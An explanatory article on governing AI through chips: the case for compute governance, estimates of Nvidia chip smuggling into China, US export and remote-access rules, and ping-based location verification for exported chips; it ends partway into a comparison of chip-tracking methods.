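# AI chips as a lever for safety and the case for open access

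## Why researchers call chips the most governable input to AI

Compute governance means using control over computing power, or information about it, to pursue public aims for artificial intelligence. Computing power, or "compute", comes mainly from AI chips, the high-end processors that companies build for AI and install by the thousand in data centres. Several governments already subsidise the manufacture of these chips or restrict who may buy them, and some researchers regard control over chips as the most practical way to make AI safer. Others argue that all countries should be able to buy chips and rent computing time on equal terms. Both positions start from the observation that a country or company without chips cannot build the most capable AI systems or run them for many users.

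To make an AI model, developers need data for it to learn from, algorithms that turn the data into a model, compute from chips to run those algorithms, and skilled people to direct the work. They use compute for training, the long calculation in which the model learns, and for inference, the far smaller calculation that runs each time somebody uses the finished model. Popular models answer so many requests that inference takes up most AI compute.

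The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Analysts measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power. The H100 came out in 2022 at about $34,000.

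An export control is a rule that forbids sending a product to certain countries or users, or requires the seller to get a licence first. On 7 October 2022 the United States prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. The same rules strictly controlled the machines and software that Chinese manufacturers would need to make comparable chips. An update on 17 October 2023 concentrated on data-centre chips and made exceptions for consumer-grade ones, such as those in gaming computers. According to Epoch AI, the government extended the controls in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold specifically in China, and partly loosened them later that year. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a more recent licensing policy for another Nvidia chip, the H200, which requires exporters to show that sales to China will not reduce the capacity available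 to American customers.

### The argument from four properties

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for governing AI through its hardware. The paper had nineteen authors from universities, research institutes and companies, including several from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In a summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues told readers that it was healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

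The case begins with the importance of compute to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Over about thirteen years the compute that went into training notable AI models doubled roughly every six months and grew 350 million-fold in all. Better hardware explains only a small part of that. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, which over thirteen years comes to less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from companies buying more chips and joining them into larger clusters. They kept paying because the results kept coming: researchers have found scaling laws, regular curves along which a model's errors on its training task shrink as compute, data and model size increase. (The curves are a poorer guide to any particular skill, which can improve suddenly.)

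Growth has slowed since then but remains fast. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. In January 2026 it counted more than 15 million H100e worldwide, needing over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs alone at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, which is about an eighth of the January total.

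Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties of compute, beyond its importance, make it governable. The first is detectability. Their example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business had announced. Nvidia sells these chips in systems of eight that draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage or cooling. Sites have since become far larger. Epoch AI estimates that the record for the biggest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which has held that record, has around 700,000 H100 equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity by Epoch AI's estimate, over forty times the power of the 2024 example. Inspectors can find such a building by satellite, but most large data centres do work unrelated to AI, so inspectors still need the owner's records to learn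 what it computes.

Excludability is the degree to which someone can keep others from using a good. Whoever holds a chip can shut other people out, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip that is busy with one calculation cannot perform another at the same time. A published algorithm is much harder to restrict. Once one person has downloaded the paper that describes it, further copies cost almost nothing, and taking down the original changes little. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Control over chips is imperfect too, since smugglers have got them past US export controls.

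The third property is quantifiability. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nobody can do the same for talent, since the usual measures, such as citation counts, favour older researchers and vary by field. However, a regulator who counts only operations per second can miss much of the growth in what chips can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its index of agent capacity also includes memory and communication between chips.

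The last property is a concentrated supply chain. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to etch the finest circuits. Epoch AI identifies another bottleneck, high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Rules that bind these few firms therefore cover most of the world's AI chips. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips come through a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. AI chips were also only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule about them need not affect phones, cars or laptops.

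Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on the four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

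The table's entries are judgements, and readers could dispute individual cells. The last column helps explain why governments should not rely only on regulating how people use AI, as they do with most products. Running one copy of a model takes little compute, so a regulator will struggle to find every copy once a developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or a thief has stolen them. Some harms also spread far beyond the computer running the model. If a model designs a new pathogen, people can share the design like any other file. The authors expect governments to regulate use as well, but they think the gravest risks require some control over development, and chips are the easiest part of development to monitor.

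### From properties to policies

Sastry and colleagues describe three capacities that governments could use compute to strengthen. They list several possible mechanisms for each but don't endorse all of them.

Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. A government could require cloud companies, which rent out most of the chips that AI developers use, to identify their largest customers and report very large jobs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, did part of this. It required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and directed the Commerce Department to draw up identity checks for foreign customers who rented that much compute. At the time, such a run would have cost at least $100 million, far more than any individual, university laboratory or start-up could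 afford. Such reports would attract spies, because whoever held them would know the state of every frontier project.

Allocation means influencing who gets compute and what they use it for. It includes subsidies for universities or poorer countries as well as export controls. The most ambitious version in the paper is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most new AI chips at market prices and release them at a pace they judged safe. If the reserve's managers concluded at a six-monthly review that AI was moving too fast for society to adapt, they might fill half of every order and hold back the rest until the next review. The drawbacks are large. Chips would cost more, the stockpile would lose value as newer chips appeared, and the managers would have a degree of power over an entire technical field that societies rarely grant to anyone.

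For enforcement, the ability to stop or punish violations, Heim and colleagues suggest changing the chip itself. A manufacturer could build chips that exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of other chips and slowly with the rest. The buyer could run ordinary workloads on them but could not efficiently join thousands together to train a frontier model, so an exporting country would not have to refuse the sale. No such chips existed when the idea was described, and the longer paper calls hardware enforcement in general "highly speculative". Governments have tried reporting rules and export controls, which serve the other two capacities, but the networking cap is a research proposal.

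### The uranium analogy

Researchers take encouragement from the control of nuclear material. Miners produce ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel for a reactor or, with further work, a bomb. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which may or may not reach a dangerous level of capability. Each stage is slow and expensive, and inspectors can watch it. International inspectors track where uranium goes and pay most attention to enrichment, because enrichment capacity largely determines how quickly a state could make its first weapon. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

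The comparison between chips and uranium is loose, as the researchers who make it admit. A chip is more like the centrifuge than the uranium, since it processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so customs officers can't detect them with anything like a Geiger counter. A buyer's intentions are also harder to infer, because a capable model has thousands of uses while enriched uranium has only a few.

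The most damaging difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a trained model consists entirely of information. A would-be bomb maker who obtains a weapon design still has to find the fissile material, and that requirement has stopped many who had the information. Anyone who downloads published weights skips the stage that needed the large cluster, so one leak can undo controls that had worked perfectly until then. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should put safeguards in place before dangerous weights become widely available. States built most of the nuclear regime over decades, in response to crises, so that precedent offers little reassurance that AI safeguards will arrive in time.

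### Better algorithms and the moving frontier

The argument also depends on AI continuing to need a lot of hardware, but researchers find ways to need less of it every year. A 2024 estimate, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines, put the efficiency gain from better algorithms at 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and the chips would also be cheaper by then.

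Sastry and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered it by separating absolute from relative capability. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls, but the compute needed for the frontier rises because the companies with the most chips apply the same improvements to ever larger clusters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress in two ways that match these two parts of the answer. It tracks how much less compute a given capability requires over time, which benefits followers, and how much more capability a given amount of compute yields, which benefits leaders.

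Later figures support both parts of the argument. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations in training; xAI's Grok 4 later used about 5 × 10²⁶. Over the same years, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

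*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports the case for governing chips, because its experiments found that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. For models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms may have yielded only a 20-fold improvement in ten years, less than the 32-fold that the paper attributes to hardware. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer. Developers with little compute have therefore gained less than the headline number suggests. But 10¹⁶ operations is a ten-billionth of a frontier run, so a result at that scale is weak evidence about a rival who has a sizeable cluster and wants to catch up.

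So the reply still holds as an account of who will lead, but it is much less reassuring about capabilities that are dangerous at a fixed level. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it stays dangerous after stronger models appear, and each year more people can afford to train such a model. The authors accept this. They suggest that controls on compute may determine when a capability spreads and who gets it first, and that governments should use the time before it spreads to build defences against it.

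### Training across many sites

Compute may also become less detectable, because developers no longer have to train a model in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two developments that policy debates tend to confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many contributors aim to pool their chips over the internet with no central coordinator, though no project has fully achieved this.

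Both use the same technique, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data and the sites periodically merge their copies. Merging used to require very fast connections, but newer methods cut the communication by a factor of up to 500. Contributors on several continents trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet, and their chips synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

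This seriously weakens two of the mechanisms described above. A developer can divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold, and the companies will struggle to notice unless they share information. The networking cap is also much less useful if training needs little networking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Ramiah and colleagues, who call the usefulness of such caps "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips. Kryś and colleagues would look instead at memory speed and at the links inside each server.

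Large sites are still visible. Epoch AI expects the biggest training runs to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that even five gigawatts is hard to supply in one place, so companies have a reason to spread training across sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, which Kryś and colleagues would call a distributed run. Each site would average more than 800 megawatts, about thirty times the power of the cluster that Sastry and colleagues used to show how conspicuous AI hardware is. Epoch AI also thinks developers will build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread training out this way.

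A truly decentralised run would be much harder to find. The number of chips required holds such runs back, because the new methods change how developers can connect hardware but leave the amount they need about the same. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that such training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute for it this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns, however, that frontier training could become harder to detect within ten years. It also cites Mueller's more radical objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governments cannot control it unless they control computing infrastructure as a whole.

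The two forecasts are compatible, because one stops at 2030 and the other runs into the mid-2030s. For the next few years, the evidence favours Sastry and colleagues. Nobody knows whether compute governance will still be viable after that. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which argues for building the capacity to halt frontier AI worldwide, partly by controlling chips, lists the viability of compute governance among its open research questions.

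### Small models and compute after training

Some dangerous models may never need a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute behind GPT-4. A rule strict enough to catch a harmful biological model of that size would also catch harmless ones. Biden's order tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but that helps only where regulators already know which field to worry about. Changing a model after training can take even less compute. Researchers used one processor and $200 to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. Sastry and colleagues offer no rebuttal on small models and say that these risks need other policies.

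A newer difficulty is that developers can now make a finished model more capable through inference, by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Some rules apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute, and Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model below that threshold might, with enough inference, match one above it. He also notes that the methods of the time tended to plateau, so most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute might be wasted on a model of GPT-4's level.

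In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) counted three or four models above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing thresholds and found that all of them count training compute and none yet places any duty on inference. It also lists ways to stay under a threshold that don't rely on inference, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one, but concludes that thresholds are still worth having as a first screen.

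The shift to inference weakens these thresholds more than it weakens control over chips, because inference runs on chips too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that heavy use may push customers towards cloud companies, which can check their identities. The same paper describes how distillation could weaken control over chips, since a small model can learn to reproduce much of what a large one does and then run on cheaper hardware. Meeting high demand still requires chips, however. Kryś and colleagues observe that publishing a model's weights is not the same as spreading its capabilities widely, because running it at scale takes specialised hardware that most people cannot afford. A country under export controls can download a good model for free and still lack the chips to run it for millions of users.

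## How well chip controls have kept compute from China

Whether China lacks those chips depends on how well controls can keep them out when smuggling is profitable. No government publishes a count of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from prosecutions, journalists' interviews with dealers, and customs records. China can also get compute without smuggling, and probably gets more of it that way.

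### Estimates of smuggling

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an early estimate of AI chip smuggling into China in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In their model, some smugglers use shell companies to buy small batches from resellers in third countries. Others set up real cloud companies abroad, order servers in bulk and smuggle only some of them into China. Grunewald and Fist gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies, a range of plausible values. They then ran the model many times with random draws from those ranges, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation.

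Researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though they warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. Their median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024. The estimates ranged from 1% to 40%, so the controls could have stopped nearly all smuggling or failed to stop a great deal of it.

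By April 2026 more evidence was available, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the flow of smuggled chips into China in two ways, one based on diversion and the other on resale. Diversion means moving a legally sold chip to a destination or user that the export rules forbid. Resale happens afterwards, when someone in China sells the chip to another buyer. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both, so the two totals should roughly agree.

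The diversion estimate starts from twelve cases found in court documents and the press. Together, the cases cover about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. The smallest involves a college student and six chips, while two cases make up almost 90% of the total.

The larger of these is the Supermicro case. On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Super Micro Computer, an American server company that one of them co-founded. The indictment did not name the company, according to *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed most of it to China. They give a dollar figure for only part of what allegedly reached China,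 $510 million of servers in April and May 2025.

The evidence on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Journalists reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's table includes the missing 50,000, although they may not be in China.

The largest uncertainty is how much diversion has gone undetected. If investigators and journalists have detected 10% of all diversion, the 282,000 known H100e imply a total of 2.8 million. At 25% detection the total is 1.1 million, and at 80% it is about 350,000. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80% (one of its notes gives 60% as the top). Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so the median draws on rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI argues that diverted chips should be easier to detect than some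 other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But CNAS calculated that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice what the US government spends each year on enforcing export controls.

Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted compute is about 530,000 H100e. This is about half of what dividing the 282,000 H100e in known cases by a 25% detection rate would give, because Epoch AI discounts the known cases first. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoints of these ranges cuts 282,000 to about 190,000. Epoch AI also expects only about 80% of reporting to be accurate, which leaves roughly 150,000. Dividing that by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation draws from the full ranges instead of using midpoints, so its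 median is somewhat lower, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. One newspaper had found more than 70 distributors and another nearly 100 shops, so the model assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. Sales per dealer are much less certain, at roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers, the median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

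Epoch AI combines the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either original one partly because averaging two uncertain numbers reduces the spread. The two methods are also less independent than they look, since they share several cases and the resale model is based heavily on Grunewald and Fist.

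*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, builds on the same CNAS figure and estimates 452,000 H100e, with a range of about 190,000 to 1.3 million. The Supermicro indictment raised the analysis's median for 2025 alone by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could produce such a gap, because smugglers need to deceive Malaysian customs but not Chinese customs, since Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips. At the prices and chip mix of the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. However,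 two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying goods differently, and some of these chips may belong to cases already in Epoch AI's table.

Enforcement has caught little of this trade in transit. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that the shipper had declared as electrical components. That shipment was worth less than half a percent of the gap in the trade data. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

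### Routes that need no smuggling

Smuggling is only one of four sources in ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to China:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

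The largest source is remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud company. A Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not buy at home, and US rules generally allowed this until November 2026. This estimate is also the least certain of the four, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

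The United States has now tried to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November, requires a licence to send AI chips to any data centre that the seller knows will supply a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials decide each application individually. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, unless an American company owns the buyer.

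Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations of a recent frontier training run. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres, because the rule counts those together. But the rule applies only where the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so its effect depends heavily on how carefully sellers and cloud companies check who their customers are and who owns them.

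On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that argues for keeping the controls, McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip approved for sale to China. In May 2026 US officials cleared sales to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but according to Forkast, a trade news site, the deals stalled while the buyers waited for Beijing's permission. China had already restricted imports of the weaker H20 after the United States lifted its own ban on that chip in July 2025. Chinese policy is therefore part of the reason Chinese data centres have fewer Nvidia chips than they otherwise would.

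Beijing would prefer its companies to buy Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's latest chip performs 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which is four years old.

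Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. About 430,000 of this year's chips depend on Samsung memory that the company stockpiled by the end of 2024 and on memory smuggled in 2025. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, also lacks the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. The controls on those machines seem to have held far better than the controls on finished chips, perhaps because the machines are too large to hide among other cargo, as dealers can do with servers.

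### What the controls have achieved

China has a small share of the world's compute, and it would be smaller without smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre. Export controls can't explain the whole gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, so they would have had less to spend on chips even without the controls. But a shortage of chips also limits how many paying customers they can serve.

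Chinese laboratories appear to be short of compute. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes reports that DeepSeek cut off long conversations and capped daily use for non-paying users. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It has already dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, as The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported in the week of the new rule. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

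These reports are good evidence that compute matters to Chinese developers, but their figures are forecasts made in the rule's first days. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which licences or further smuggling might prevent.

Chinese laboratories have kept producing strong models, so sceptics can fairly question the value of the controls. Moonshot's Kimi K3 attracted wide attention in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then accused the company of acquiring servers with restricted Blackwell chips and using more of the chips in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as The Next Web's Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported. In November researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell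 Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), though these signs alone cannot show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them. If Kratsios is right, K3 suggests that laboratories can get around the controls, and it offers little evidence that they can do without the chips.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation from an Anthropic model. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated distillation methods as chip controls tightened. Distillation lets a developer that is behind benefit from compute that another developer paid for, and chip controls do not prevent it.

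A more fundamental criticism is that the controls build up the industry they are supposed to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that stricter controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. The controls plausibly raise demand for Chinese chips, since a company that can't rely on Nvidia has a reason to put up with Huawei's software. But Beijing's reluctance to admit the H20 and H200 suggests that it would favour Chinese chips even without US restrictions. For now, supply limits the Chinese industry more than demand does, and the controls on chipmaking machines and memory hold supply down. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least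 a few years. The controls therefore make compute scarcer in China today, and any boost they give Huawei would mostly hurt the United States later.

This evidence doesn't settle whether the controls make AI safer. They could widen the gap between American and Chinese developers without reducing the overall chance of serious harm. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the remote-access rule on the grounds that advanced models could help hostile states develop weapons or conduct cyberattacks. Delaying that would improve the security of the United States and its allies. For harms that could come from any country, the controls mainly provide extra time to build defences. But they don't require American companies to spend that time on safeguards, and the companies could use their lead to build more dangerous systems sooner.

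The details of the policy suit competition with China better than safety in general. A data centre may still rent 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. Those chips could perform 10²³ operations in about four days, enough to train a biological model the size of AlphaFold 2. H200 licences require that sales not reduce supply to American customers, which protects those customers but does not restrict what the Chinese buyer trains.

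The controls may even reduce regulators' visibility into AI development, which Sastry and colleagues counted among the main safety uses of compute. Cloud companies could report what a Chinese laboratory rents, but the owner of a smuggled chip has good reason to hide it, and American regulators have no access to a Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia. When the controls push a Chinese laboratory from rented chips to smuggled or domestic ones, they reduce its compute but make its work harder to monitor.

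## Whether chips can be located after export

Regulators could recover some of that visibility if they knew where chips went after a sale. To catch diversion, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and checks on buyers abroad. But an AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of those sales. "Location verification" means any method a regulator or seller uses to check where an exported chip is.

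### Timing a signal

The most promising method is ping-based location verification, which limits where a chip can be by timing a signal between it and a server at a known place. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains how it would work. Each chip holds a secret key that identifies it. A trusted server, or "landmark", sends the chip a challenge, and the chip uses its key to compute a reply that no other chip could produce, so another computer close to the landmark can't answer in its place. The landmark times the exchange and halves the result to get the one-way time.

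Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the one-way time is *T* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance between the chip and the landmark is

*D* = 200 × *T* kilometres.

A chip any farther away could not have answered so soon.

IAPS works through an example with real internet delays. Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Tokyo. A landmark in Osaka measures a one-way time of 4.665 ms, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka. All of China is farther away, which rules it out. A landmark in Shanghai measures 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. All of China and Japan are within that distance of Shanghai, so the second measurement doesn't help.

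The Osaka result rules out China by only a small margin, because the nearest Chinese territory, where China borders Russia and North Korea, is roughly 960 km from Osaka. IAPS also considers a stricter calculation that uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which no signal can exceed. This raises the limit from Osaka to 1,400 km, far enough to include Shanghai. A regulator who wanted the stricter guarantee would need a landmark nearer the chip, preferably in Tokyo.

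### What a slow reply means

The method can show that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot prove that a chip was smuggled. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because distance sets a minimum travel time, but a slow reply may only mean that the network was busy or the route indirect. In one of IAPS's examples, data going from Moscow to New York passes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covers 11,050 km instead of 7,500. Regulators can reduce this problem by repeating the test, since a single fast reply is enough to confirm a chip's location.

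False alarms could still overwhelm investigators. IAPS tried the vacuum limit on real delays and found that the test might fail to clear legitimate chips more than half the time. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 chips, of which 100 are in China, and half of the legitimate ones fail. The regulator would have 4,950 false alarms and at most 100 real ones, so only about one alarm in fifty would point to a smuggled chip. Far fewer legitimate chips would fail if there were more landmarks, placed closer to the data centres, but IAPS left the design of that network to later work.

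A chip that stops responding to location checks may have been smuggled, or its owner may have switched it off. IAPS suggests that regulators investigate chips that stop responding and chips whose response times suddenly change. These investigations would be more useful with a central registry recording who bought each chip and where it should be.

The method is easier to use on some important smuggling routes because the distances are long. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland, so a chip that replied to a landmark there within 10 ms each way could be shown to be outside mainland China. Checking chips near borders is harder. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland, which is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's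 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the best accuracy is about 20 miles. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

This limits what the method can do for safety. IAPS hoped that regulators might also use it to discover large clusters that could be training advanced models, but that would require locating chips to within a few kilometres. IAPS therefore treats general geolocation as an unsolved problem and recommends using ping-based checks soon, but only to show that chips are not in restricted countries.

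A capable state could probably defeat location checks. IAPS expects that most other smugglers would find large-scale evasion impractical if regulators combined pings with a registry. Its later paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argues that a check is worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if some people can evade it.

### Pings compared with inspections

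CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares the alternatives more systematically. It covers five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which somebody visits the data centre
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning (GPS), inferring a location from the networks a chip connects to, and pings

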